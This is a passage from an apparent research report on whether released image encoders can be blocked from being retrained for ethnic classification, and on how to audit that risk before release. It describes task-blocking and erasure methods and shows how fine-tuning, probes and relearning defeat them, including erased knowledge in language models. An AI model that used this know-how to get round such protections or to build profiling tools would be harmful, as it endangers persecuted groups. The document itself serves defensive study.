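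To test fine-tuning for race, Song and Shmatikov fine-tuned the unprotected gender classifier on roughly 400 to 2,000 faces labelled by race and compared it with a network trained from scratch on the same faces. The fine-tuned network was 4.7 points better with the smallest set and between 0.3 and 2.8 points better with the larger ones. The advantage is small, but the starting model was a tiny network trained on one yes-or-no question with low-resolution pictures. A general encoder has learned far more, so its advantage would probably be larger.

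They tested fine-tuning after removal using identity instead of race, with 74,000 photographs of 500 celebrities. The network again learned to classify gender, and they removed identity information from one of its five layers at a time. They then repurposed the network to recognise individuals, starting from each layer in turn. The table gives the results for the middle of three removal strengths.

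| Layer where they removed identity | Change in gender accuracy | Best repurposed network, compared with training from scratch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First | −4.5 points | 1.5 points worse |
| Second | −6.0 points | 0.4 points better |
| Third | −1.9 points | 1.9 points better |
| Fourth | No change | 5.1 points better |
| Fifth | −0.7 points | 7.2 points better |

Removal in the last two layers barely reduced gender accuracy and did little to prevent repurposing. Removal in the first layer blocked repurposing but made the gender classifier noticeably worse. At the highest strength, it lowered gender accuracy by 45 points, to the level of always guessing the more common gender.

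### Task blocking

In *Self-Destructing Models* (2023, first appeared in 2022), Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues had a different goal from erasure, which was to make adapting a released model to a harmful task no easier than starting from random weights. They call this "task blocking" and call a model with this property "self-destructing". They think developers may wish to block race detection, among other uses, but they did not test it.

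Their measure is the few-shot performance improvement:

$$\mathcal{E}^{n}(\theta) = \max_{f \in \mathcal{F}} \mathcal{M}\big(f(\theta, D_n)\big) - \max_{f \in \mathcal{F}} \mathcal{M}\big(f(\theta^r, D_n)\big)$$

Here $\theta$ is the released weights, $\theta^r$ is random weights in the same network, and $D_n$ is $n$ labelled examples of the harmful task. $\mathcal{F}$ is the set of training recipes that the misuser has the resources to try, and $\mathcal{M}$ is a score such as accuracy. For example, a misuser with 200 labelled faces might try 50 recipes from each starting point. If the best accuracy is 65% from the released model and 40% from random weights, the improvement is 25 points. Henderson and colleagues average this improvement over several values of $n$, and a fully blocked model scores zero or less.

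Taking the maximum makes the measure strict, because a block that stops most recipes still fails if one succeeds. The comparison with random weights is less satisfactory, because for faces the best alternative may be a public CLIP model. A new encoder could show a large few-shot improvement over random weights but no uplift over that model, and blocking the encoder would then protect nobody. Henderson and colleagues make the same point about restricting access, which fails when an equally capable model is free to download.

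Their method, meta-learned adversarial censoring, has two nested loops. The inner loop plays the misuser. It takes a copy of the current model, attaches a small classifier for the harmful task and trains both for $K$ steps on harmful-task data. The outer loop checks how well the copy did after each step, then changes the original weights so that the copy would have done worse:

$$\tilde\theta \leftarrow \tilde\theta - \eta\, \nabla_{\theta}\Big(\ell^{d} - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \ell^{h}_{k}\Big)$$

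$\ell^d$ is the model's error on the task it should still perform, $\ell^h_k$ is the copy's error on the harmful task after $k$ steps, and $\eta$ is the size of each change. The update therefore lowers the first error and raises the second. The outer loop also improves the simulated misuser's starting classifier and learning rate, so the model trains against an increasingly strong misuser. With $K = 0$ there is no inner loop, and the method is ordinary adversarial removal.

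With only two categories, a classifier that is always wrong is as informative as one that is always right, since anyone can swap its answers. Henderson and colleagues therefore readjusted the copy's final output before measuring its error, which slightly improved the blocking.

They tested the method on BERT-tiny, a very small language model, using short professional biographies. The aim was to block the model from learning to identify the subject's gender while keeping its ability to identify the profession. With the original text, a randomly initialized network learned gender to over 90% accuracy from ten examples, so pretraining could add almost nothing. They therefore replaced all pronouns with "they" and "their".

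After 50,000 steps of blocking, the model was fine-tuned on gender with 50 tuning trials, and the whole search was repeated six times with different data. The best trial was chosen using the full evaluation set, which favours the misuser, but the blocked model still performed only about as well as one with random weights at every dataset size. Ordinary adversarial removal had no visible effect after fine-tuning. The number of fine-tuning steps simulated during blocking mattered a great deal, but 16 were enough to bring performance close to random, even though the real fine-tuning ran for up to 1,000.

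The blocked model still learned to predict professions from few examples, and did so better than the ordinary BERT-tiny. This comparison favors the blocked model, since blocking had included training on professions. Nobody tested whether it could still learn a third task, which people want a general model to be able to do.

The experiment also covers only one tiny text model and one attribute, and the developer knew the harmful task in advance and had data for it. Henderson and colleagues leave larger models, related datasets and other fine-tuning methods to future work. They warn that collecting data for a harmful task carries its own risks. To block a Uyghur classifier this way, a developer would first have to collect labelled photographs of Uyghurs.

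### Blocking in pretrained image models

*SOPHON* (Deng, Pang and colleagues, 2024) applied the same idea to image models. Its method alternates between two phases. The first simulates 50 steps of fine-tuning on the blocked task, with varied training settings, and changes the model to raise the error over the whole simulated run. The second trains the model normally on the original task to preserve its performance there.

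Maximising the usual loss makes training unstable, because the weight updates grow as the model gets worse. The team therefore used two replacement losses whose updates shrink as the model fails. The first needs labels and suppresses only the task those labels define. The second needs only pictures and trains the model towards giving every category the same probability. In the team's hypothetical example of racial profiling, the first loss, given faces and race labels, would suppress race classification and could spare gender classification, while the second would suppress every classification task on faces.

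The main experiment used an image classifier trained on ten easy ImageNet categories. The blocked task was CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories of animals and vehicles. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy after 20 passes through the fine-tuning data. Random guessing would score 10%. Non-transferable learning, an earlier defence, trains a model to fail on chosen images but does not simulate fine-tuning.

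| Starting point | Accuracy on original task | CIFAR-10, training all weights | CIFAR-10, training the last layer only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random weights | None | 62.7% | Not tested |
| Unprotected model | 99.6% | 84.8% to 85.1% | 44.5% |
| Non-transferable learning | 90.2% | 84.4% to 86.7% | 56.2% |
| SOPHON | 96.2% | 13.3% to 15.2% | 10.4% |

Fine-tuning completely undid non-transferable learning. SOPHON survived fine-tuning, and the model it protected was a far worse starting point than random weights. Deng and colleagues obtained similar results on seven blocked tasks and six network architectures. On the five classification tasks, the protected models scored between 8.8% and 19.6% after fine-tuning.

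Faces appear only in the other two tasks, which aimed to stop an image generator from learning to produce them. On CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, the protected generator's error after 20 passes was 0.705, compared with 0.479 for one trained from scratch. None of the experiments tested classifying people by race or anything else.

The resistance also weakened with longer training. Under three of the five optimisers (rules for adjusting the weights), accuracy was still rising after 20 passes, so the team trained for another 30. Two of these optimisers ended at 78.8% and 75.6%, 10 to 13 points better than training from scratch. The third averaged 49.8% with a standard deviation of 32 points over five runs, so the block held in some runs but not others.

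Reaching those scores took 40 to 50 passes instead of three or four, which Deng and colleagues describe as ten times the effort. The block does increase the training needed, but 50 passes here are only 12,500 updates to a network with 54 million weights, so the total effort may still be small. The block failed Henderson's standard in those runs because the protected model was a better starting point than random weights.

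### Independent tests of claimed resistance

Hong, Xiang and Liu (2025), in *Toward Robust Non-Transferable Learning*, tested SOPHON and four other methods on a common benchmark. They trained each model to recognise objects in one of two image collections, CIFAR-10 and STL-10, and to fail on the other. Then they attacked each model with a tenth of the training data, for up to 50 passes, on a single consumer graphics card.

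The table shows the highest accuracy on the blocked images after each type of attack. A model with no block and no fine-tuning scored 65.7% on these images.

| Method | Before attack | Using labelled blocked images | Using unlabelled blocked images | Using only permitted images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NTL | 9.9% | 37.8% | 52.8% | 44.3% |
| CUTI-domain | 10.7% | 15.9% | 63.8% | 61.0% |
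| H-NTL | 9.9% | 53.3% | 42.1% | 63.7% |
| SOPHON | 24.8% | 72.9% | 56.7% | 60.1% |
| CUPI-domain | 11.3% | 58.4% | 43.6% | 60.6% |

All five methods failed against at least one type of attack. CUTI-domain resisted attacks that used labelled images well, but lost most of its protection against an attacker without labels. SOPHON, the only method designed to resist fine-tuning on the blocked images, ended with the highest accuracy.

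This result is somewhat unfair to SOPHON. Its block was weak from the start, at 24.8% instead of about 10%, and its accuracy on the permitted images was only 69.5%, compared with 88.2% for an ordinary model. Hong and colleagues note that SOPHON needs an extremely long training run, and 50 passes may not have been enough. The network was also an older design than the one in SOPHON's main experiment. Even so, a defence that works only with the right network and extensive tuning is a poor basis for a release decision.

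The main results don't include a comparison with a network trained from scratch on the same tenth of the data, so they do not show how much the protected models would help someone misusing them. The blocked task may also be easier to recover than ethnic classification. The blocked and permitted images show the same ten kinds of object, so a model that recognises trucks in one collection needs little more to recognise them in the other.

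### Blocks aimed at probes

Other methods target the cheaper attack, training a probe on a frozen encoder. Zheng, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective*, try to make that training slow. When a probe learns by small repeated corrections, its speed depends on the condition number $\kappa$, which compares how sharply the error changes in the steepest and the flattest directions. After $t$ steps, the squared distance from the best weights is at most

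$$\Big(1 - \frac{1}{\kappa}\Big)^{t}$$

times the starting distance. With $\kappa = 10$, less than 0.003% of the distance is left after 100 steps. With $\kappa = 210$, as much as 62% may remain.

The method changes the encoder so that $\kappa$ rises for the harmful images and falls for the original ones. The experiments used two networks trained on ImageNet, and the blocked tasks were identifying car models and identifying the country of a photograph. In ResNet-18, an older standard network, $\kappa$ rose 2.4-fold for cars and 3.3-fold for countries, but ImageNet accuracy fell from 68.2% to 62.4% with cars blocked and 65.0% with countries blocked. In a vision transformer, a newer type of network, $\kappa$ rose 7.9-fold for cars and 20.9-fold for countries, and ImageNet accuracy rose by about one percentage point.

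A 21-fold slowdown would not deter anyone from training a face probe. Going from $\kappa = 10$ to $\kappa = 210$ raises the number of steps needed for the same precision from 100 to about 2,200. If each pass over the saved embeddings takes half a second, training time grows from 50 seconds to about 18 minutes. In the linear case that Zheng and colleagues analyse, the best possible probe is as accurate as before if the encoder's transformation is invertible.

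*Probe-Me-Not* (Ding, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) presents EncoderLock, a method meant to make the probe fail outright. It finds the few weights that matter most for the prohibited images and least for the permitted ones, and changes only those. As it does so, it keeps training new classifiers against the encoder, so that the block does not depend on one particular probe. On ResNet-18, with ten easy ImageNet categories as the permitted task, probe accuracy on military vehicles fell from 60.6% to 11.5%, while accuracy on the permitted task fell from 96.6% to 94.2%.

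A developer can use EncoderLock without a labelled set of prohibited images. Accuracy on military vehicles fell to 18.3% when it was trained with unlabelled images, and to 23.7% when it was trained with pictures that an image generator made from a written description. For ethnicity, the second method could spare a developer from collecting photographs of a persecuted group, although generated faces represent some groups badly.

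Ding and colleagues assume that the misuser cannot see or change the encoder's weights, as with a hosted service, and they do not claim that the block survives full fine-tuning. In their tests with digits, locking ResNet-18 changed at most about 0.04% of its weights, so the encoder kept most of what it had learned.

### Relearning erased concepts in language models

More recent work on language models routinely includes a relearning test. In *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (June 2026), Suslik, Shafran and Geva erased 18 topics, such as Harry Potter and the Second World War, from two downloadable models. They then fine-tuned each model on a small set of paragraphs about the topic and tested it with four-option multiple-choice questions. Their own method, EMBER, removes topic-related components from token embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent pieces of words at the model's input.

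The table shows Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on questions about the erased topic. The model scored 84.4% before erasure, and guessing would score 25%. RMU and CRISP are earlier erasure methods, and SNMF is a variant the team built to work alongside EMBER.

| Method | After erasure | After relearning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RMU | 22.8% | 70% |
| RMU with EMBER | 22.2% | 47% |
| CRISP | 36.9% | 76% |
| CRISP with EMBER | 26.9% | 52% |
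| SNMF with EMBER | 29.1% | 35% |

Immediately after erasure with RMU, the model did no better than guessing, so an audit without a relearning test would have passed it. Retraining on a few paragraphs then restored most of what it had lost. The best combination regained only six points, but it did more damage to neighbouring knowledge. Accuracy dropped from 92.4% to 76.4% on similar topics and from 65.0% to 60.4% on a broad test of general knowledge.

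Suslik and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who understands the edit might be able to reverse it in some models. Even if not, their success may not carry over to faces. A few paragraphs cannot contain everything about Harry Potter, so a model that has truly lost the topic will still lack most of it after training on them. But someone who fine-tunes an encoder on labelled faces supplies the distinction that the developer removed, so the encoder only has to provide good general descriptions of faces.

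### Filtering the training data

A developer could also try to prevent the model from learning about ethnicity by filtering its training data. If this worked, fine-tuning would have no hidden ability to uncover, but it is unclear which data to filter.

Removing captions that name ethnic groups should make prompting less accurate but would do much less against a probe. Removing some groups of people from the training data does not seem to help either. Song and Shmatikov trained four more gender classifiers, each on faces of a single race, and tried to predict race from the embeddings of a mixed set of test faces. Accuracy was between 60.8% and 62.0%, almost the same as the 62.2% for the classifier trained on everyone.

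This network was small, so the result may not hold for a large encoder, although Glocker's team found the same pattern in chest X-rays. Both results suggest that ordinary visual features separate the groups, and that a network learns these features from almost any set of similar images.

The more drastic option is to remove every picture of a person from the training data. That would probably weaken a frozen encoder's embeddings for faces, but the encoder would still learn general features such as edges, textures and shapes, which fine-tuning can build on. In Deng's experiment, earlier training on just ten categories raised CIFAR-10 accuracy from 62.7% to about 85%. It is still unknown how much an encoder trained without pictures of people would help with faces, but a fairly small experiment could measure this.

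### Blocking one facial trait and keeping the rest

Most of the successful blocks separate tasks that have little in common, such as recognising dogs and recognising digits. Ethnic classification overlaps with nearly every other face task because it relies on cues such as skin tone, hair and the shape of the eyes and nose, which a model also needs to describe a person, match two photographs or estimate age.

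Ding and colleagues found that locking the encoder against military vehicles hardly affected probes for ordinary vehicles or animals, but seriously damaged a probe for distinguishing types of firearms. The lock had shifted the encoder's attention away from gun barrels, which help identify both tanks and rifles. They also found blocking harder when the permitted and prohibited images were similar.

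Zheng and colleagues show that the strength of immunisation depends on how differently the harmful and the permitted images vary. If their main directions of variation line up perfectly, no encoder can slow one task and speed up the other. The condition number of a probe trained with squared error depends on the embeddings, not the labels. Ethnicity and age are different labels on the same photographs, so probes for the two have the same condition number. The method could therefore slow all learning from faces, but not the learning of ethnicity alone.

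This argument does not apply to methods that use labels, such as Henderson's and SOPHON's first loss, but the redundancy of the ethnicity signal is still a problem for them. *SensitiveNets* (2019) froze a network trained to verify identity and trained a new output layer on 9,000 photographs to sort faces into three ethnic groups. The classifier was still accurate with only 10% of the network's features. A block therefore has to reach almost every part of a face embedding.

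Song and Shmatikov suspect that the problem is intrinsic, and that there may be no set of features from which a model can tell a face's gender but not its race. Their results support a weaker claim. Removing identity from the first layer did stop repurposing but lowered gender accuracy by 4.5 points, so some separation was possible with a loss of accuracy. Nobody has measured how much accuracy would be lost by removing ethnicity from a large encoder, across the range of tasks that use pictures of faces.

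How much usefulness a model loses also depends on its purpose. An encoder for plants or satellite images doesn't need to process faces at all, and SOPHON's second loss would be a reasonable way to try removing that ability. A general model for photographs would become much less useful without it.

A block that worked would also prevent audits like Girrbach's of web images, because the training run is the same whether someone wants to measure discrimination or practise it.

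## How a release audit could test the risk

Nobody has yet shown how to publish an encoder that other people can't retrain for ethnic classification. A developer who worries about this has to measure the risk before deciding whether and how to publish. A release audit is the set of tests that inform that decision. Developers already run many tests on encoders before release, but they rarely test how well an encoder sorts people by ethnicity.

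### What developers test and forbid now

OpenAI's 2021 work on CLIP is an early example of testing for misuse. In the surveillance-camera test, adding a nearly correct caption to the choices cut accuracy from 91.8% to 51.1%, and CLIP did little better than guessing on small details, such as whether someone was standing in a corner of the picture. Agarwal and colleagues also tested whether CLIP could name celebrities. The most accurate version they tested was right for 59.2% of pictures when choosing among 100 people and 43.3% when choosing among 1,000, though nobody had trained it for this. OpenAI's researchers concluded that CLIP had little to offer for common surveillance tasks, which better tools already covered, but they thought it could enable niche uses for which no tool existed and let people with less skill carry them out.

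Encoder developers have since concentrated on fairness. *Fairness Indicators for Systematic Assessments of Visual Feature Extractors* (2022) proposed three standard tests that use labels such as gender, skin tone and income. In *SigLIP 2* (2025), Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues measured how often Google's successor to SigLIP associates random objects with men rather than women. One version of SigLIP made this association more than 85% of the time, and the SigLIP 2 version of the same size did so about 57% of the time. *DINOv3* (2025) reports that Meta's encoder did 23% worse on pictures from the lowest income group than on those from the highest, and that its scores for Europe and Africa differed by over 14%.

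These tests check whether an encoder works equally well for everyone, not how well it can sort people. Tschannen and colleagues count it as progress in cultural diversity that SigLIP 2 identified the region a photograph came from 44.4% of the time, up from 36.2%, when given ten examples per region. In an audit for ethnic classification, though, a similar rise in a probe's score would indicate greater risk.

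The model cards contain even less. Google's card for *SigLIP 2 So400m*, a version downloaded about 800,000 times in a month, lists zero-shot classification as an intended use and has no section on limitations or misuse. Meta AI's *Model Card for EUPE*, which covers a family of small encoders from 2026, has no section on bias or risks either. It does say users can attach "simple linear layers" without fine-tuning, which is how a linear probe works.

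Licences vary a lot, even within one company. Meta's *LLaMA License Agreement*, written in 2023 for a language model, prohibited both surveillance and "biometric processing". Meta's *DINOv3 License* (2025) prohibits military, nuclear, espionage and weapons uses and requires users to obey privacy law, but it does not mention surveillance or biometrics, so it does not clearly forbid ethnic classification in a country where that is legal.

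| Model | Licence | Limits relevant to ethnic classification |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA (text, 2023) | Meta's own | No surveillance, no biometric processing |
| SigLIP 2 (2025) | Apache 2.0 | None |
| DINOv3 (2025) | Meta's own | None by name, but users must follow privacy law |
| Sapiens2 (2026) | Meta's own | No surveillance, no biometric identification |
| MoE-ViE (2026) | CC BY-NC 4.0 | Non-commercial research only |

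The licence for SigLIP 2 appears on another of its model cards, *SigLIP 2 Base*, and Meta moved DINOv2 to the same permissive terms. Meta released MoE-ViE for research, which rules out commercial products but doesn't target any particular harm. The Sapiens2 terms come from ComfyUI-FFMPEGA's *Sapiens2*, a copy of the model hosted by another project. According to Meta's *Sapiens2-5B*, the model learned from a billion pictures of humans, so a stricter licence is sensible. But "biometric identification" usually means working out who someone is, so that clause might not cover a camera that only sorts strangers into groups, though the surveillance clause is more likely to.

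### Whether EU duties reach an encoder

The European Union's AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that shows "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, which could include an encoder. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a model normally counts if its training took more than $10^{23}$ operations and it can generate text, speech, images or video. An encoder that outputs only embeddings normally falls outside the definition because it generates none of these. The guidelines allow exceptions for models that don't meet these criteria but are still general enough, so a developer can't be certain that an encoder is excluded.

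SigLIP 2 is a close case. Its largest image encoder has a billion weights and was trained on 40 billion examples, each with 256 image patches. Assuming two operations per weight per patch, and that training on an image takes three times as much computation as processing it, training the encoder took about $6 \times 10^{22}$ operations. The text encoder and other parts add more, so the model may be near the limit. During training it also had a component that wrote captions, but Google left this out of the release, so the published model can't generate anything.

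The Act doesn't require the publisher of an encoder like SigLIP 2 to test it for ethnic classification, whether or not the encoder counts as a general-purpose model. Developers of general-purpose models must document them, adopt a copyright policy and summarise their training data, though the Act relaxes some of the documentation requirements for open-source releases. They must evaluate a model for dangers only if it has "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above $10^{25}$ training operations, well over a hundred times the estimate for SigLIP 2.

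### An audit assembled from separate studies

No one appears to have published a full release audit for ethnic classification. The protocol described here combines steps that researchers have tried separately, mostly on other attributes. *Pretrained, Frozen, Still Leaking* (2026), which audits models that turn brain-wave recordings into embeddings, is the closest to it in form because it ends with a decision to release or block.

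| Step | Published support | What that study tested |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Define the misuse and the categories | Henderson and colleagues | Blocking gender prediction in a text model |
| Keep people apart between training and test data | George and colleagues | Recognising individuals from CLIP, DINOv2, DINOv3 and SSCD |
| Try several kinds of probe at fixed label budgets | George and colleagues; Sourget and colleagues | Identity; race in chest X-rays |
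| Compare with baselines | Henderson and colleagues; *Pretrained, Frozen, Still Leaking* | Gender in text; properties of brain waves |
| Repeat after any removal | George and colleagues; He and colleagues | Identity; treatment history in chest X-rays |
| Report uncertainty | *Pretrained, Frozen, Still Leaking*; He and colleagues | As above |

### Defining the misuse

Henderson and colleagues point out that a developer has to define a harmful use before blocking it. An auditor also has to define the use before testing for it. For ethnic classification, the definition should state who the misuser is, how many labelled photographs they have, which groups they want to tell apart and what access they have to the model. Auditors would need different tests for a police supplier with a research department than for a landlord with 200 photographs.

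FairFace's seven groups are the obvious starting point because many published figures use them. However, FairFace scores don't show how well an encoder would separate one minority from one majority, as the documented Chinese systems did. Testing every possible pair of groups is impossible, so a developer could choose a few distinctions of different difficulty, including a hard one such as telling Chinese, Japanese and Korean faces apart, and report each result separately.

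The audit also has to test how well ethnicity can be predicted, because embeddings that are hard to link to individuals may still reveal it. *Quantifying privacy risks in foundation model representations of brain MRI* (2026) provides some direct evidence that one test can't replace the other. The study tested how easily five models' embeddings of brain scans could be linked to the same patient, and separately how well a classifier could predict the patient's sex. On one dataset, balanced accuracy for sex ranged from 68% to 91%. The two tests ranked the models differently, so a developer who chose the model with the least linkable embeddings could have ended up with one that revealed more about sex.

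An audit should test the parts of the model that users will be able to access. If the weights will be public, it has to include the inner layers. *Perception Encoder* (2025), which introduces another of Meta's encoders, found that the encoder's best general embeddings came from intermediate layers, not the output. A probe on the last layer alone could miss the strongest signal.

### Choosing the people and the number of photographs

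FairFace's photographs came mostly from Flickr, and the people in them never agreed to be part of a test of ethnic classification. FHIBE is a better basis for the audit because its subjects gave consent. Sony distributes it through the Mozilla Data Collective. Its labels record self-reported ancestry, so a developer who also wants perceived-ethnicity labels could, if the dataset's terms allow it, ask several annotators to label the photographs and record how often they agree.

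The size of the test set determines how precise the results can be. If a probe's true accuracy is $p$, the number of test images needed for a 95% margin of error $m$ is

$$n = \frac{1.96^2\, p\,(1-p)}{m^2}$$

For an accuracy of 75% and a margin of one percentage point, this gives $3.84 \times 0.75 \times 0.25 / 0.0001$, or about 7,200 images. With 500 images the margin is 3.8 points, and two encoders that score 72% and 75% could easily be equally good. FairFace's roughly 10,000 validation images give a margin of about 0.85 points overall, but measuring accuracy to within one point for each of seven groups would take about 50,000 images.

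The formula assumes that the images are independent, but photographs of the same person are not. If a probe misclassifies one photograph of someone, it will probably misclassify the next one too. With $k$ photographs per person and a correlation of $\rho$ between the results for any two of them, the effective number of images is $n / (1 + (k-1)\rho)$. FHIBE has 10,318 photographs of 1,981 people, about 5.2 each. If $\rho$ is 0.5, they are equivalent to about 3,300 independent images. If the developer uses half the people for training, about 1,700 remain for testing, and the margin of error at 75% accuracy is roughly two percentage points.

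Developers can partly make up for this by testing two encoders on the same photographs. If exactly one encoder's probe is right on 10% of 10,000 independent images, the margin of error on the difference between their scores is about 0.6 points, compared with 1.2 points if each encoder had its own set of 10,000 images.

### Testing each rung at fixed budgets

The audit should test four methods in order of effort: prompts, a linear probe, a nonlinear probe and fine-tuning. It should include the nonlinear probe because Sourget and colleagues found that a small neural network could detect race in chest X-ray embeddings where a linear probe had missed it. Prompts need no training labels, but for each of the other methods, the developer should measure accuracy using training labels for 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 people.

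George and colleagues took a similar approach to identity. They used 1, 4 and 16 photographs per person, tested a linear and a nonlinear verifier, and ran five repetitions with different photographs. Repetition matters most when there are few labels, because the score then depends heavily on which people are in the sample. The developer also needs to say whether the number of labels is a total or applies to each group. A classifier cannot learn much about seven groups from ten people in total, but ten may be enough for two groups.

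Labels used for choosing settings should count towards the budget. A misuser with 100 labelled faces has to set some aside to find out which learning rate works. A developer who chooses settings using 10,000 extra labelled faces will get a better result than that misuser could. Henderson and colleagues did this deliberately to favour the misuser, which is reasonable for showing that a block holds but would overstate what someone with 100 labels can do.

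Three rungs that need training, four budgets, five repetitions and three starting points (the new encoder, the same network with random weights, and the best public encoder) make 180 combinations. With 50 tuning trials for each, the number that Henderson's team allowed, this comes to 9,000 training runs. Of these, 6,000 are probes, which train quickly on saved embeddings, but the other 3,000 are fine-tuning runs. A developer can run fewer trials as long as every starting point gets the same number, because an encoder with more trials will look better for that reason alone.

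### Comparing with what already exists

A high score doesn't show that releasing the encoder would make ethnic classification any easier. Henderson's formula subtracts only the score from random weights. Uplift at a budget of $n$ labelled people should subtract the best alternative available:

$$U(n) = A_{\text{new}}(n) - \max\{A_{\text{random}}(n),\ A_{\text{public}}(n),\ A_{\text{tool}}\}$$

where each $A$ is the best accuracy from that starting point, and $A_{\text{tool}}$ is the accuracy of a ready-made classifier that needs no labels. The table shows how different the answers can be, using invented figures for a seven-group test.

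| Labelled people | Random weights | Best public encoder | New encoder | Gain over random weights | Gain over public encoder |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 16% | 36% | 37% | 21 points | 1 point |
| 100 | 21% | 58% | 61% | 40 points | 3 points |
| 1,000 | 35% | 69% | 71% | 36 points | 2 points |
| 10,000 | 55% | 74% | 75% | 20 points | 1 point |

If someone can also download a classifier that scores 73% on the same groups, about what the public CLIP fine-tune reports, the new encoder gives no uplift with fewer than 10,000 labelled people. With 10,000, the uplift is one percentage point, because the best alternative is then the public encoder, which scores 74%. If no ready-made classifier covers a distinction, the audit compares the new encoder with the public encoder.

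Labels may not be the main constraint, because multimodal models can now produce them for common categories. Henderson and colleagues define a second measure for this situation, which is how much computing the released model saves in reaching a chosen accuracy. If a network with random weights needs 20 hours on a graphics card to reach 70% and the released encoder needs two, the saving is 18 hours. As with accuracy, comparing the released encoder with the best public encoder would be more informative than comparing it with a network with random weights.

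The probes also need controls. *Pretrained, Frozen, Still Leaking* recommends two for every release, one random and one with shuffled labels, and subtracts the higher control score from the real one. In one test, the embeddings scored 0.399 and the controls 0.085 and 0.032, which left a gain of 0.314 with an interval from 0.260 to 0.368. The audit blocks the release of these embeddings, whereas a policy that treats embeddings as anonymous because they are not the original recordings would allow it.

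### Repeating the tests after removal

A developer who has applied concept erasure or task blocking should rerun the whole audit on the altered model, including the fine-tuning rung, and check that the model is still useful. The brain-wave audit counts a defence as successful only if it passes both a privacy test and a usefulness test, because a model that had stopped working would pass the privacy test alone.

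A single score for the whole test set can also miss information that remains within subgroups. He and colleagues used LEACE to remove signs of past treatment from chest X-ray embeddings. The embeddings passed two ordinary audits, but the treatment was still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis. Similarly, a probe on face embeddings might fail to separate ethnic groups across the whole test set but still separate them among, say, women over 60. The developer should therefore repeat the probes within each age band, sex and place where the photographs were taken.

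He and colleagues also describe the opposite error, in which an overall audit can count a permitted inference as a leak. If a service openly reports the country where each picture was taken, anyone can guess ethnicity from the country better than chance, and removing ethnicity from the embedding would not change that.

Small subgroups limit how precisely an audit can measure accuracy. In each of He's five test portions, 3,174 images showed neither a collapsed lung nor a chest tube, but only 34 showed a tube without a collapsed lung. An accuracy of 75% measured on 34 images has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points.

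### What a score means for the people scanned

When a group is rare, even an accurate classifier can be wrong about most of the people it flags. OpenAI's probe on CLIP was right for about 93% of White faces and 93% of all others. Suppose a camera classifier is right for 93% of a minority and 93% of everyone else, and the minority makes up 1% of passers-by. Of 10,000 passers-by, 100 belong to the minority, and the classifier flags 93 of them. It also flags 7% of the other 9,900, which is 693 people. Only 93 of the 786 people flagged, about 12%, belong to the minority.

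If the minority made up 10% of passers-by, about 60% of the flags would be correct. If it made up 1%, at least half of the flags would be correct only if the classifier wrongly flagged no more than about 0.9% of other people.

The technology can still be dangerous despite these errors. A buyer may not care about the 693 people wrongly flagged, and the 2017 Chinese police draft required only 70% accuracy. A buyer could also reduce false flags by combining several sightings. If two cameras made independent errors and the system flagged only people picked out by both, 64% of the flags would be right. The errors are probably not independent, because Khan and Fu found that classifiers' disagreements were concentrated on particular individuals. The improvement would then be smaller, and the same people would be stopped repeatedly.

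An audit should therefore report sensitivity and specificity for each group at a few assumed population shares, as well as overall accuracy.

### Setting a threshold

Agarwal and colleagues asked what "sufficiently safe" behaviour would be for a model like CLIP but didn't answer, and there is still no agreed threshold for ethnic classification. A limit on accuracy would be of little use. Public encoders already score above 70% on seven groups, so a limit below that would rule out nearly every useful new encoder while leaving the existing ones in circulation.

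A limit on uplift makes more sense, but small increases can add up. If each new encoder may exceed the best public one by two points, five releases in a row can add ten points without any of them failing the audit. Measuring uplift against the encoders available on a fixed date prevents this. But once someone else publishes a better encoder, a developer who keeps the old baseline will hold back a model that adds nothing to the risk. Reporting uplift against both baselines would at least show which situation applies.

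The developer should also base the decision on the upper end of the uncertainty interval rather than the estimate. Suppose the limit is two points and the measured uplift is one point. With the 0.6-point margin calculated above, the true uplift is probably below 1.6 points, and the encoder passes. With only 500 test images, the margin would be about 2.8 points, the upper end would be 3.8, and the encoder would fail. This rule gives developers a reason to measure carefully. If the decision depended on the estimate alone, a developer could pass by luck with a tiny test set. The limit should be in writing before anyone sees the results.

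### Uplift or a lower skill threshold

Critics of uplift tests can reasonably object that accuracy is the wrong thing to compare. OpenAI's researchers thought that CLIP was no better than existing surveillance tools but could still enable new people to conduct surveillance. Prompting removed the need for training data, and a new encoder that is no more accurate than the old ones might remove another obstacle, for example by running on a cheap camera. EUPE's smallest version has six million weights and is meant for such devices.

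A developer could reply that skill is no longer much of a barrier, since a coding assistant can write the training script for a probe. That makes the remaining difference between encoders small, but it also means that more people can misuse any of them. An experiment could partly settle the dispute. A developer could give non-specialists a fixed amount of time and the same labelled photographs, let half of them use the new encoder and half the best existing tools, and compare the results. To limit the harm, they could sort faces by a harmless visible trait, although the result might not hold for ethnicity.

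### Openness and the need for labels

Publishing weights has benefits that an audit for misuse does not measure. Most of the evidence on what encoders reveal about race exists because researchers could download the models. Without public weights, Birhane and colleagues could not have compared 14 CLIP-style models, and Krug and Stober could not have examined individual layers. Henderson and colleagues add that a small research group may not have the money and staff to run a hosted service, so a rule against open release would favour large companies.

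Labels create a similar conflict. Discrimination is hard to detect without recording people's ethnicity, but that is also what a misuser does. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026) used patients' race to check 299 disease classifiers for differences in performance. The classifiers were built on chest X-ray encoders, including one with random weights. AUROC did not differ significantly by race for any classifier, but the false-positive rate did for 259 of them at one hospital and 140 at the other.

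Removing all demographic terms from the training reports barely helped. In the same study, 25 of the 26 classifiers built on encoders trained this way still had a significant racial difference, compared with 26 of 26 for encoders trained on reports that named the patient's race, sex and age.

This is a strong argument for having labels in a test set, but not for building a classifier. If people have reported their own ethnicity, a developer can compare error rates between groups without predicting it. A classifier is needed only for data without labels, as in Girrbach's audit of millions of web images. Labellers can also put people in the wrong group, as Meta acknowledged when it introduced its own fairness benchmark.

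### Consent of the groups tested

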